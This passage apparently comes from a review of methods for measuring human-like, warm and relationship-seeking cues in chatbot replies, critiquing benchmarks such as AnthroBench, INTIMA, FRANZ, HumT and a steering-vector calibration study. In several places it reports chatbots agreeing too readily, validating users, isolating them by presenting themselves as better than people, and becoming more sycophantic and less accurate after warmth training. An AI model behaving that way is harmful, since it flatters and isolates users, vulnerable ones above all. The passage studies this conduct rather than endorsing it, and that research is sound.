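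The participants also described the chatbot in a short paragraph. Ibrahim and colleagues scored these descriptions with AnthroScore, which uses a language model to estimate whether human pronouns or non-human ones such as "it" better fit the thing described. At the median, a human framing was four times as likely as a non-human one in the high-cue group and three times as likely in the low-cue group (p < 0.05). Participants weren't rating human-likeness when they wrote these descriptions, so the survey difference is less likely to have come only from the wording of the questions.

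#### Two conditions, fourteen behaviours

The experiment shows that AnthroBench can distinguish a very human-like chatbot from a deliberately impersonal one, but not how perceptions change in between. A third version with half as much human-like behaviour could have a mean rating of about 3.6 if perceptions rise steadily, 3.25 if people notice nothing until the cues become blatant, or 4.2 if moderate cues are convincing and extreme ones look fake. All three ratings are consistent with the two measured means. Kirk and colleagues found that users preferred moderately relationship-seeking models, which is a reason to take the last possibility seriously.

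Ibrahim and colleagues also ran AnthroBench on Gemini 1.5 Pro without either system prompt, and its cue frequencies fell between those of the two prompted versions. Participants rated only the two prompted versions.

The experiment also can't show which behaviours mattered. The high-cue prompt told the model that it was sentient and embodied, that it had relationships, a history and emotions, and that it could befriend and comfort the user. If a user suggested going for a run, it was supposed to agree. The low-cue prompt ruled all of this out and allowed the model to say that it was just a language model. Perhaps empathy alone accounts for the difference, or perhaps the invented body does. Testing every combination of the fourteen behaviours would take 16,384 versions of the chatbot, but testing every combination of the four categories would take only sixteen. Even five versions, one with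 all four categories and four that each leave one out, would show whether any category was indispensable. At about 550 people per version, these would need about 2,750 participants.

The four models in the benchmark differed far less from one another than the two experimental versions did. So the experiment gives little support for ranking models with similar profiles, which is what people usually want from a benchmark.

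### INTIMA: low, medium and high

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built *INTIMA*, a companionship benchmark, from users' accounts. They searched the ChatGPT forum on Reddit for posts containing the word "companion", found 698, and picked out 53 with detailed personal stories. From these they derived 31 user behaviours, such as naming the chatbot, preferring it to people or turning to it in grief. Three language models each wrote four prompts for every behaviour, and the researchers dropped four poor ones, leaving 368. One prompt is "I think I'm going to call you Nova. It feels right, you know?"

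The scores describe the model's reply, which can have any of ten traits. Four are companionship-reinforcing: agreeing too readily, presenting itself as human-like, keeping the user engaged, and isolating the user by presenting the chatbot as better than people. Four are boundary-maintaining: redirecting the user to other people, admitting that it can't replace a professional, explaining that it is a program, and resisting the user's attempts to treat it as human. The other two, giving adequate information and going off-topic, are neutral.

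A reply can reinforce companionship and maintain boundaries at once. When a user wrote that the chatbot was the only one who truly understood them, Claude replied that it was "genuinely glad" and also encouraged the user to nurture their human relationships. Subtracting one group of traits from the other would lose information, because a reply with many traits from both groups would get the same score as a reply with none.

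Kaffee and colleagues had one judge model, Qwen-3, rate the "relevance" of each trait to the exchange as low, medium or high. "Relevance" is ambiguous, so the ratings don't clearly measure intensity. A high rating could mean that the trait is strong, that it takes up much of the reply, or that it is very likely present. The scale also has no level for "absent", so a reply without the trait and a reply with a faint trace of it can both get "low". They report no human check of the ratings.

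They tested Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and all four reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. The difference was largest for Gemma-3 and smallest for Phi-4. Each model's profile across situations was more informative than this ranking. When users spoke of love or friendship, Claude was the most likely of the four to resist being treated as human. When users revealed a vulnerability such as loneliness or grief, Claude and Gemma-3 were the least likely to set boundaries.

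#### Turning the labels into numbers

In October 2026, Kwok, Ning and colleagues applied both benchmarks' labels to newer models in *Beyond Small Talk*, to test whether a model's behaviour depends on what the user disclosed earlier in the conversation. Simulated users disclosed things at four depths, from public facts about themselves to emotional vulnerability, and the researchers varied the order and number of the deeper disclosures. Three judge models (Qwen3-32B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3 27B) scored each reply once on thirteen AnthroBench behaviours, the ten INTIMA traits and three measures of social sycophancy. All three judges were also target models, so each scored some of its own replies.

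For each of INTIMA's traits, the final label was the most common of the three judges' labels. When all three differed, which happened in 1.57% of cases, Qwen3-32B's label was used. Kwok and colleagues then coded low as 0, medium as 1 and high as 2, and summed the four companionship-reinforcing traits into a score from 0 to 8. They acknowledge that this scoring assumes equal distances between the levels.

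The procedure treats the same labels as two types of scale. Taking the most common label and letting one judge break ties ignores the labels' order, as if they were nominal categories. If three judges all disagree on a three-level scale, one must have said low, one medium and one high, so the order alone would suggest medium. The arithmetic then treats the labels as an interval scale, with equal steps between levels. Ties were so rare that ignoring the order hardly matters, but assuming equal steps affects every average.

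Like any sum of cues, the total from 0 to 8 can give the same score to replies with different cues. A reply rated high for agreement and low for everything else scores 2, as does one rated medium for isolation and for presenting itself as human-like, and low for the rest. Coding "low" as 0 also treats faint traces of a cue as if the cue were absent.

The averages were still useful for comparing models with people. Kwok and colleagues scored the human supporters in a collection of emotional-support conversations the same way. All eight models they tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, showed more empathy and more validation than the humans. The empathy gap ranged from about 14 to 59 percentage points, depending on the model and on how the user's disclosures developed. On INTIMA's agreement trait, the models scored 0.40 to 1.19 points higher on the scale from 0 to 2. The agreement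 gap assumes that the points on this scale are equally spaced, but the empathy gap needs no such assumption because it is a difference between two frequencies.

The study also shows that how often a cue appears depends partly on what the user has previously disclosed. The researchers gave four of the models the same test messages after different disclosure histories, and 119 of 832 comparisons (14.3%) differed significantly. Relatability differed in 11 of 32 comparisons, empathy in 3 and personal history in none. Two laboratories could therefore use the same definitions and judges but report different frequencies because their simulated users had disclosed different things.

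### FRANZ: nine cues in a million replies

The June 2026 audit *Not What, But How* used yes-or-no labels on a much larger scale. Its framework, FRANZ, scores how a reply is framed, including whether it sounds like a cultural insider's and whether it generalizes about groups. For human-like cues, it uses nine behaviours from AnthroBench and leaves out sentience, pronouns and everything physical. The researchers argue that text alone can't verify embodiment. That seems a weak reason, since text can't verify claims about a childhood either, and a judge only has to identify whether a reply makes the claim.

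They collected 376,350 questions from 57 Reddit communities connected with seven countries and had three open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Ministral-3-14B) answer each one. This produced about 1.1 million replies. Llama-3.1-8B then judged every reply for each of the nine cues.

Most replies had no human-like cues. Gemma and Ministral showed more than Llama, but no cue appeared in more than about 15% of any model's replies, and nearly all the variation was in empathy, validation and emotions. Gemma usually scored highest on validation, while Ministral more often scored highest on emotions. In AnthroBench, validation alone appeared in more than half of every model's messages. The studies differ in their target models, prompts, judges and number of turns, so we can't say which of these caused the difference in rates. A 40% validation rate, for example, therefore means little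 without knowing which test produced it.

The audit also found that replies written as if by an insider were more likely to be empathetic, validating or emotional. But a phrase such as "I understand how frustrating that is" can count as evidence of both an insider's perspective and empathy, and the same model judged both. The researchers therefore describe the association as robust only under a single family of judges.

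#### Checking the judge's answers

Two annotators checked the judge's labels on 150 query-response pairs, marking each of the nine labels per pair as correct or incorrect. One annotator accepted 83% of the labels for validation and the other accepted 87%. Both accepted at least 94% of the labels for every other cue, and all 150 for personal history.

These figures are weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy than they look. If a cue appears in 2% of replies, a sample of 150 will contain about three cases, and a judge that always answered "no" would be right 98% of the time. The researchers balanced the sample by community, country and question category, but that doesn't guarantee more examples of rare cues. Seeing the judge's answer may also have made the annotators more likely to accept it, since raters who labelled AnthroBench messages from scratch agreed with one another much less, especially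 about empathy. Llama wrote all the replies in the sample, so the check provides little evidence of how well the judge labelled replies from Gemma and Ministral.

### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Cues covered | Unit scored | Levels | Rater | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnthroBench, Ibrahim and colleagues | 14 human-like behaviours | One message in a five-turn conversation | 2 | Three judge models, three answers each; text search for pronouns | 4, all from 2024 |
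| INTIMA, Kaffee and colleagues | 10 traits: 4 reinforcing, 4 boundary-maintaining, 2 neutral | One reply to a single prompt | 3 | One judge model | 4, including o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Disclosure study, Kwok and colleagues | 13 AnthroBench behaviours, 10 INTIMA traits, 3 measures of sycophancy | One reply in a conversation with controlled disclosures | 2 (3 for INTIMA's traits) | Three judge models, one answer each | 8, including GPT-5.6 Sol |
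| FRANZ, *Not What, But How* | 9 AnthroBench behaviours | One reply to a Reddit question | 2 | One judge model | 3 open-weight models |

None of these schemes has a label for warmth. Empathy and validation come closest, but a message can be warm without either.

### What a count leaves out

Consider two replies to a user who has just passed an exam:

> I feel so happy for you! The next form is due on Friday.

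> I feel a kind of grief whenever you close this window. After you told me about your father I couldn't think about anything else, and when you finally came back with this news I was shaking with relief.

A yes-or-no label for emotions counts each reply once. If an update replaced every confession like the second reply with a remark like the first, the model's frequency of claimed feelings wouldn't change. A profile with many labels would catch part of the difference, because the confession might also count as a claim to have a body. But the profile would still treat a mild confession and a desperate one alike.

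Judges who give yes-or-no labels still have to decide how much of a cue is enough, and the count also depends on that threshold. Suppose that out of 100 replies, 30 contain no claimed feeling, 40 a slight one such as "Glad to help", 20 a moderate one and 10 a strong one. A lenient judge who counts slight claims reports 70%, while a strict judge who starts at moderate ones reports 30%. Both apply the label consistently, but readers can't tell the threshold from the percentage alone. If researchers switch from the lenient judge to the strict one between two tests, a model that hasn't changed may seem to have become much colder.

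Kaffee and colleagues found that longer replies were more likely to show any given trait, as one would expect, since they offer more opportunities for it to appear. If a developer makes a chatbot more talkative, the share of messages with a cue can rise even though the cue is no more common per sentence. Length could also explain some of the gap between the models and human supporters if the models wrote longer replies. Reporting cues per thousand words as well as per message would help to separate the effect of length from how often the cue is used.

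Finally, a frequency can't exceed 100%, so once nearly every reply validates the user, counting those replies can't show whether the model has become more effusive.

### Why binary labels are still useful

A yes-or-no label needs only one boundary, which a researcher can often settle with a definition and a few examples. For instance, AnthroBench's instructions for human raters contrast "I love going on walks with my dad", which implies that the speaker has a father, with "Going on walks with your dad sounds like a great idea", which does not. A five-point scale needs four boundaries, and it would be much harder to write an example that separates a 3 from a 4 for empathy.

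The labels are also easier to check, because a rater can point to the sentence that justifies a "yes" for personal history, while a disagreement over whether a reply deserves a 3 or a 4 may be a matter of taste. Frequencies can also be compared as ratios, such as "twice as often", which most ratings of intensity cannot.

Cues marked as present or absent are also easy to reuse. FRANZ and the disclosure study both took behaviours from AnthroBench's list and looked for them in different models, using different judges. Because the judges differed, we can't compare the percentages directly, but it is clear what each study was looking for.

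Invented backstories are rare and explicit, so counting them loses less information than counting something as pervasive as validation. AnthroBench's judges matched the human majority more closely on personal history than on empathy, which also suggests that binary labels work best for explicit claims.

Several yes-or-no questions together can capture some differences of degree. For a backstory, we could ask whether the reply claims a past, whether it describes a particular event, and whether it names a person, place or date. "I've had some tiring first weeks" gets one yes. "In 2009 my sister Ann carried me home from the bakery, asleep" gets three. The number of yeses ranks these claims by how specific they are, and each answer is still easy to check, but the steps may not be equal. Warmth is harder to divide this way. A greeting, an exclamation mark and a word of praise may each add a little,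 but a message can have all three and sound insincere, or have none and still sound kind.

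## Scoring tone from word probabilities

Tone is hard to break into yes-or-no questions, but it affects how probable a text is in a given setting. For example, "Happy to help!" is more probable after "my friend said" than after "the manual said". Researchers can use a language model to calculate the probability of the same words in two settings, then use the ratio as a score. The score is continuous and doesn't require ratings from a person or a judge model.

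### AnthroScore: which pronoun fits

Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, used this idea to measure how far a text treats a particular thing as human. They took sentences that mention a piece of technology, such as "the system" or "the model", and replaced the mention with a blank. RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in blanks, then gave the probability of human pronouns such as "he" and "she" and of non-human ones such as "it". The score for a sentence is

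*A* = ln (probability of human pronouns ÷ probability of non-human pronouns)

and the score for a text is the average over its sentences. Suppose that in "___ struggles with long questions" the human pronouns have a probability of 0.30 and "it" has 0.10. The ratio is 3, so the score is ln 3, or about 1.10. A score of 0 means that the two kinds of pronoun are equally probable.

Two of the researchers checked the metric by labelling 400 sentences as anthropomorphic or not, without seeing the scores. The sentences they labelled anthropomorphic were more likely to have above-average scores. However, the average score in the random part of the sample was −3.28, which means that "it" was about 27 times as probable as a human pronoun. The check therefore supports the ranking of sentences but not zero as the boundary between human and non-human framing. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm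 benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) did use zero as a boundary, counting an abstract as anthropomorphic if any sentence in it scored above 0. By this measure, the share of anthropomorphic abstracts among computer science papers rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. This version is easier to interpret, but it reduces a continuous score to a yes-or-no label.

A sentence can get a high AnthroScore even when it denies that its subject has a human quality, because the score depends on framing rather than on what the sentence asserts. One of the high-scoring examples in the 2024 paper begins "Large language models don't actually think", where "think" presumably makes a human pronoun more probable despite the negation.

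The method suits abstracts and headlines about a system but not a chatbot's own replies, because a reply like "Happy to help!" doesn't mention the chatbot, so there is nothing to replace with a blank.

### HumT: who would have said this

HumT, the later metric by Cheng and colleagues, works on any text because it puts the speaker in front of the text instead of looking for one inside it. The scorer is GPT-2, which predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage. For a text *s*, the researchers compute this for three versions and take

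HumT(*s*) = ln [ (*P*("He said *s*") + *P*("She said *s*")) ÷ *P*("It said *s*") ]

They use only the first 300 characters of *s*, and they average each probability over 100 runs to reduce noise.

The probabilities are tiny, but only their ratio matters. Suppose the probabilities of the "He said", "She said" and "It said" versions are in the ratio 3 to 1 to 1. The two human versions together are then four times as probable as the "It said" version, so the score is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the "It said" version were four times as probable as the other two together, the score would be −1.39. Each doubling of the ratio adds 0.69. Among the paper's examples, "You can call me Claude" scores above zero and a piece of Python code scores below it.

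A positive score doesn't by itself show that a text sounds more human than not. The published formula uses the probability of the whole string, so the score depends partly on how common "He said" and "It said" are before any text follows. The formula also compares two human openings with one non-human one. Even if all three openings were equally common, a text that was equally probable after each of them would score ln 2, or 0.69. This shifts every score by the same amount, so texts can still be compared with each other.

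The distances between scores have a definite meaning, unlike the distances between ratings from 1 to 5. A gap of 0.69 always means that one ratio is twice the other. But these are ratios of GPT-2's probabilities, so they don't answer Michell's objection that nobody has shown attributes like human-likeness to be quantities. We can't tell from the formula whether readers hear the same increase in human-likeness from 0 to 0.69 as from 0.69 to 1.39.

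### SocioT: warmth, distance, gender and status

Different openings give different scales. Cheng and colleagues call the resulting family SocioT:

| Scale | Openings that raise the score | Openings that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | The friend / lover / mentor / idol said | The stranger / enemy / examiner / dictator said |
| Social distance | My friend / partner / girlfriend / boyfriend / husband / wife said | The stranger said |
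| Gender | She said | He said |
| Status | He commanded / proclaimed / demanded | He pleaded / mentioned / asked |

Despite its name, the social-distance scale gives higher scores to closer relationships. The researchers used status instead of competence because they couldn't separate competence from the topic of the prompt.

Topic is a problem for the other scales too. "This election used FPTP" (first past the post, a voting system) isn't unfriendly, but it scores below zero on warmth because an examiner is more likely than a friend to say it. Text at the bottom of the warmth scale may therefore be hostile or just impersonal. HumT scores also average higher for life advice than for coding, so a fair comparison of two chatbots needs the same prompts for both.

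### Checking the scores against people

Four students who were familiar with the project labelled 600 texts each. For each of the five scales (HumT and the four in the table), they read 60 chatbot replies and 60 passages from the web, chosen to cover the range of scores. They chose between two options for each text, such as whether it seemed more likely to come from a human-like or a non-human-like entity. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters beyond chance, was above 0.6 for human-like tone and social distance and above 0.4 for warmth and gender. For status, agreement was moderate on chatbot replies but only fair on web text.

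On every scale, texts with a positive majority label had a higher average score than texts with a negative one. The smallest difference was 0.78 standard deviations. If scores on that scale are roughly normally distributed, a text labelled positive would outscore one labelled negative about 71% of the time, which is better than chance but too low to order individual pairs reliably.

These labels can't show whether the scores capture degrees of tone, because a metric that separated warm texts from cold ones but ordered the warm ones at random could pass the same test. A better test would be to show raters two warm texts, ask which is warmer, and check how often the one they choose has the higher score.

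### What goes with human-like tone

In chatbot replies, HumT correlated strongly with closeness (*r* = 0.87), strongly but negatively with status (*r* = −0.80), and more weakly with femininity (*r* = 0.47) and warmth (*r* = 0.45). Cheng and colleagues see a risk of reinforcing stereotypes, because replies that sound more human also tend to sound more feminine and subservient.

Some of this correlation may come from the method. GPT-2 produces every score, and the openings overlap. For example, "she said" raises both HumT and the gender score. If GPT-2 associates exclamation marks with people rather than things and also with friends rather than strangers, an exclamation mark will raise both HumT and closeness, whether or not readers make either association. The researchers got the same results when they removed openings one or two at a time, so no single phrase is responsible. But they still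 used GPT-2 for every score. Computing HumT with one model and SocioT with another would show how much of the correlation depends on using the same model for both.

HumT also cannot substitute for a warmth score, because the two correlate at only 0.45 and so share about 20% of their variance.

#### Do people prefer it?

The paper's most surprising result concerns preferences. Cheng and colleagues scored more than 400,000 examples from five datasets that record which of two replies to a prompt was preferred. In all five, the preferred replies had lower average HumT. The difference was largest in PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries and many questions about values. The two averages there were 0.04 and 0.08, a difference of about 4% in the underlying ratio. (The text of the paper gives the higher figure to the preferred replies, apparently by mistake, since its conclusion is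 the opposite.)

There were exceptions. Preferred replies to greetings had slightly higher scores, but the difference was not statistically significant. The difference for maths questions in another dataset was also not statistically significant.

The preference pairs are weaker evidence about tone than their number suggests. One of the datasets, UltraFeedback, records the preferences of an AI system, not users. In many pairs, the two replies also come from different models, so they differ in more than tone. When asked its age, one model answered "i am 30 years old" and another explained that it was an AI. People may have preferred the second answer because it was true.

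The researchers also ran an experiment that comes closer to isolating tone. They fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 on 500 pairs of replies in which the preferred one had the lower HumT, then asked crowdworkers to compare its replies with the original model's. The crowdworkers preferred the less human-like reply for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%, but the difference was not significant. Some liked the original because it was friendlier, while one complained of its "bestie vibes". People evidently disagree about human-like tone, and we can't see this disagreement in an average.

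### Tone without content

HumT and SocioT measure a reply's tone rather than its claims. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about its childhood. The reply "Leeds, 1987 to 2005. Primary education at two schools" invents a human past, but it would probably get a low HumT score because it reads like a form. "What a lovely question! I'm an AI, so I never had a childhood, but I'd love to hear about yours!" would probably score high, even though it denies having had a childhood.

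The 2026 study *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* found a similar split in real outputs. The researchers gave four models 690 simulated requests to judge who was wrong in an everyday conflict, such as a quarrel with a relative or a colleague. GPT 4.1 Mini had the highest average scores for human-like tone, warmth and closeness, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest. But Gemini used first-person pronouns far more often, in 83.62% of its replies compared with 11.88% for GPT 4.1 Mini.

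Cheng and colleagues found "I" to be among the features most associated with high HumT, so the reversal shows that a pattern across individual texts need not hold between models. The reversal may also depend on which part of the reply each measure covers. If the pronoun count covered whole replies and HumT only their openings, a chatbot that opened with plain advice and said "I" later would look impersonal by HumT but human-like by its pronoun count.

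All four models had positive averages on all three scales, which the researchers take as evidence of human-like style. Given the problem with zero, the differences between the models are more reliable evidence than whether the averages are positive. The researchers acknowledge that HumT and SocioT assume a human style is friendly and intimate, which may overlook people who are rude or cold. A chatbot that insulted its users like a bad-tempered colleague might sound human and still get a low warmth score.

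### Tracking a model as it becomes warmer

A score that doesn't require raters is useful for comparing thousands of texts. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models on replies that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound warmer. They saved copies of the models at several stages of training and used SocioT's warmth scale to score each copy's replies to 1,500 prompts. Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they used the copies from the second pass to study how warmth affects accuracy.

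The training and the metric had similar targets. In the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the rewriting prompt asked for messages "as if spoken by someone's closest and most supportive friend". SocioT then measured, in part, how probable the replies were after "friend said". A rising score shows that the training changed the style as intended, but it is not independent evidence that people would find the replies warmer. The researchers tested that with human ratings, which confirmed that the fine-tuned models seemed warmer than the originals.

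Two details make their scores hard to compare with anyone else's. They normalised the scores, so the numbers on their graph are not raw log ratios. They also list the warm openings as "*My* friend said", "*My* mentor said" and so on, whereas Cheng and colleagues use "The". If the calculation matched the description, "my" appeared only on the warm side, and the scale would partly measure how personal a text sounds.

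SocioT scores only the first 300 characters of a reply, so its score would include an opening such as "I'm so glad you asked" but leave out a closing "I'm always here for you". In the accuracy tests, replies averaged 877 characters before the warmth training and 734 after it, so the limit would cover about a third of an average reply before training and two-fifths after. Scoring a reply in successive blocks of 300 characters would show whether its warmth lasts beyond the opening.

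### Adapting AnthroScore to a chatbot's own replies

Researchers still use AnthroScore for its original purpose. In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied it to discussion of language models in health in news outlets and press releases and on YouTube, TikTok and Reddit.

Miller (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling*, tried this scoring method on a chatbot's own replies. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 30 software questions many times, either with no system prompt or with one that ruled out first-person pronouns, expressions of feeling, pleasantries and similar wording. Since the replies rarely mention the chatbot in the third person, Miller replaced the first "I" or other first-person pronoun in each sentence with a blank. If a sentence had no such pronoun, Miller added "The" and a blank at the start. The average score was −0.96 without the system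 prompt and −1.94 with it.

As Miller points out, the extra opening makes "it" more probable whatever the sentence says. The opening was added to 77% of sentences without the system prompt and 99% with the prompt, a difference that could account for the whole gap in scores. Suppose that, with or without the prompt, sentences containing a first-person pronoun average 2.5 and all others average −2.0. The overall averages would then be about −0.97 and −1.96, almost exactly as reported, and the score would reflect little more than the share of sentences containing a first-person pronoun. Miller treats the score only as support for a direct count of human-like wording, which fell from 1,233 instances to 33.

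### GPT-2 as the measuring instrument

A HumT score depends on the model used to compute it. If GPT-2 assigned the human versions of a reply four times the probability of the non-human one, the score would be 1.39. If a newer model assigned them nine times the probability, the same reply would score 2.20 and exceed a limit of 1.5 that it had met under GPT-2.

Changing the scorer might also change what the score means. GPT-2 dates from 2019, when people had written nearly all the cheerful offers of help in its training text. Newer models are trained on web text that includes many chatbot replies, so they may assign a fairly high probability to "Happy to help!" after "It said". The tone that raises HumT under GPT-2 could then lower it under a newer model. Cheng and colleagues also note that GPT-2 reflects the norms of American English, a limit that a newer model wouldn't necessarily remove.

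Keeping an old scorer like GPT-2 is useful because anyone can download it and its weights don't change. Researchers who score a chatbot every month can be sure that a shift in the scores comes from the chatbot or the prompts. They can't be sure of this with a commercial judge model that its provider may update.

This may be why the 2026 study of warmth training still used GPT-2. There seems to be no published conversion from GPT-2 scores to those of a newer model. Researchers could try to build one by scoring the same few thousand texts with both models. If the two sets of scores rank the texts in nearly the same order, a formula could convert one set to the other. If the rankings differ substantially, no formula based on the score alone can do this, and researchers would need human ratings to determine which ranking is closer to what readers perceive.

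## Rating intensity, checked against a model whose warmth can be adjusted

Human ratings of intensity also need checking, and one way is to have people rate texts whose intensity was set in advance. The fullest attempt so far to calibrate a scale for relational cues is a December 2025 study by Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They used a version of Llama-3.1-70B that they could make more or less relationship-seeking by changing a single number. They asked people to rate its replies at different settings, then used those settings in two trials with about 3,500 participants.

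### How steering works

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and the next layer works from those numbers. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations at one layer to shift the model's replies, in this case towards relationship-seeking. They first multiply the vector by a number, λ. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At λ = 0.5 they add half the vector, and at λ = 1 they add all of it. At λ = −1 they subtract the vector, which makes the model colder and more formal.

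The definition of relationship-seeking is broad and includes humour, expressions of personality, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs that the model is invested in the user.

To find the vector, they used nearly 16,000 training examples written by three language models. Each example has a prompt, a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding reply. The training procedure adds or subtracts the vector at random, then adjusts it to reduce

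loss = −ln σ(0.1 × *d* × (*s* − *a*))

*d* is 1 when the procedure adds the vector and −1 when it subtracts it. Steering multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor, and *s* and *a* are the natural logs of the factors for the seeking and avoiding replies. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If adding the vector doubles the probability of the seeking reply and halves that of the avoiding one, *s* − *a* is ln 2 + ln 2, or 1.39, and the loss falls from 0.693 (its value with no steering) to 0.626. When *d* is −1, the loss falls if subtracting the vector has the opposite effect, so training favours a vector that works in both directions.

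The procedure only adds or subtracts a whole copy, so researchers have to test whether half a copy has half the effect. The unit and the zero are also conventions. One unit of λ is the amount of change the training happened to produce, and λ = 0 is the ordinary manner of Llama-3.1-70B, which already has some warmth. In Stevens's terms, λ is at best an interval scale of relationship-seeking.

### Six sliders and a ranking

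In the calibration study, 297 people each read three ready-made conversations, one from the unsteered model, one from a negative setting and one from a positive setting. They then chatted with the model at a random setting. The settings ran from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5.

After each conversation, participants set six sliders, each running from 0 to 100: unsociable to sociable, insensitive to sensitive, cold to warm, impersonal to personal, robot-like to human-like, and tool to friend. The average of the six was the relationship-seeking score. Three more sliders, for coherence, clarity and grammar, gave a coherence score.

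In five quick trials, the participants also ranked four replies to the same prompt from most to least relationship-seeking. Later they chatted with four versions of the model at once and ranked those. Ranking is a useful check on the sliders because people who never move a slider below 50 can still say which of four replies is the friendliest.

Perceived relationship-seeking rose with λ (p < 0.001), and coherence showed no significant linear trend. Kirk and colleagues concluded that the vector changes relationship-seeking linearly between λ = −1 and 1. They left ±1.5 out of the main trials and the published calibration curve after early analyses suggested that replies were worse at those extremes.

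A significant linear trend shows that ratings rise, but it doesn't by itself show that they rise in equal steps, because a curve that rises steeply and then flattens can also have one. The test is also a poor way to detect incoherence, because the linear trend would be zero if coherence fell equally at both ends. The researchers also fitted curves that could bend, and they describe the loss of coherence as minimal.

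Even a perfectly straight line between λ and the slider ratings wouldn't fully answer Michell, because both scales could be uneven in the same places. But λ comes from arithmetic inside a model and the ratings come from people moving sliders, so there is no obvious reason for them to be uneven in the same way. A straight line would therefore give the slider scale some support, and few rating scales for text have even that much.

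The linear range applies to this vector and may not hold for others. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested steering on many kinds of behaviour and persona. As vector strength increased, trait expression typically rose, peaked and then fell, while coherence dropped throughout. A similar scale for another cue, such as claimed feelings, would need its own calibration study.

### Why not just use a prompt?

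It would be simpler to tell a model to be "slightly warm" or "very warm". Kirk and colleagues compared steering with this approach by prompting Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o to show the same number of levels of relationship-seeking. A GPT-4o judge then scored the replies from 1 to 10:

| Method | Rise in score per unit of λ, or the equivalent step in prompts |
|---|---|
| Steered Llama-3.1-70B | 2.39 |
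| Prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.83 |
| Prompted GPT-4o | 0.78 |

They report that steering gives three times stronger control than prompting GPT-4o and 1.3 times stronger than prompting Claude, but lowers coherence by about 0.2 points.

The ratios depend heavily on which value of λ the researchers treated as equivalent to each prompt. If they had paired the same prompts with values half as large, Claude's slope would have doubled to 3.66 and exceeded Llama's. The models differ as well as the methods, because the comparison is between a steered Llama and prompted versions of Claude and GPT-4o. The researchers also used GPT-4o's scores to help select the vector, which may have given steering an advantage.

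*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) raises a more general problem with such ratios, which depend on the dose and break down near the top of a scale. At 2.39 points per unit, raising λ from −2 to 2 would add 9.6 points, but a scale from 1 to 10 spans only nine. The slope must therefore flatten somewhere, and a ratio of slopes depends on how much of the flat part it includes.

A better argument for steering is that users can't easily undo it by asking. The researchers simulated users who asked the model partway through a conversation to act more like a close friend or more like a tool. At λ = ±1.5, the steered model's score moved by less than 0.25 points. When users asked the prompted models to be less relationship-seeking, their scores fell by 3.9 to 4.5 points, which nearly erased the difference the prompts were meant to create. In a month-long trial, participants would probably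 make such requests, and some would end up with a different level of relationship-seeking from the one they were assigned.

Unsteered Llama was about as easy to sway as the prompted models, with a shift of 4.2 points. This makes λ = 0 an unreliable reference point in long conversations, so the main analysis compares positive with negative settings. However, the test covered only ±1.5, and the trials used nothing stronger than ±1, where the weaker steering may be easier to override.

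### Placing 100 models on the scale

The steered Llama's λ scale is more widely useful if other models can be placed on it. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4.1 scored these models' replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10, along with the steered Llama's replies to the same prompts at five values of λ. A model's place on the scale is the λ at which the steered Llama gets the same score. With invented figures, if the steered Llama scores 5.0 at λ = 0 and 6.5 at λ = 0.5, a model that scores 5.8 belongs at about λ = 0.27.

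The median model released in 2025 fell at that point, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.39. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year on average (95% interval 0.69 to 1.20). Each model counts equally regardless of how widely it was used, so this is a trend in what developers released, not in what people used.

Using Llama as a reference standard corrects for a judge that scores every model too low or too high by the same amount. If GPT-4.1 scored everything a point lower, Llama's scores in the example would fall to 4.0 and 5.5 and the other model's to 4.8, but that model would still belong at 0.27. The reference doesn't help if the judge is severe only towards some models, or if it responds to features that people don't notice. GPT-4.1 was the only judge, so the comparison can't rule out either problem, and the interval around 0.27 doesn't allow for them.

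The scores also depend on the prompts, which came from the steering vector's test set. Language models wrote them to bring out differences in relationship-seeking. Some ask a model how it *would* respond to a user instead of having it respond. A chatbot that describes itself as a neutral tool but gushes in conversation could score lower on these than its users would expect.

The biggest gap is that people rated only the steered Llama. We know how people and GPT-4.1 rate its replies at λ = 0.5, but not whether people would find another model with the same GPT-4.1 score equally relationship-seeking. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by picking a dozen models that GPT-4.1 places at different points on the scale, mixing their replies with steered ones, and having people rate them all on the same six sliders. If people rate a model placed at 0.27 much higher than Llama at 0.27, the scale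 doesn't transfer to that model.

### What the doses did to people

The longer trial began with 2,028 British adults, of whom 1,996 completed at least one session. They talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), to personal topics or UK policy, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. In the shorter trial, 1,506 people had one session, and 1,303 of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

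These are some results from the four-week trial, in points on scales from 0 to 100. The middle column compares people at positive settings with people at negative ones:

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Change with λ |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | +7.4 | Highest at moderate settings |
| Engaging | +5.4 | Highest at moderate settings |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Highest at moderate settings |
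| Felt connected and understood | +10.3 | Highest at moderate settings |
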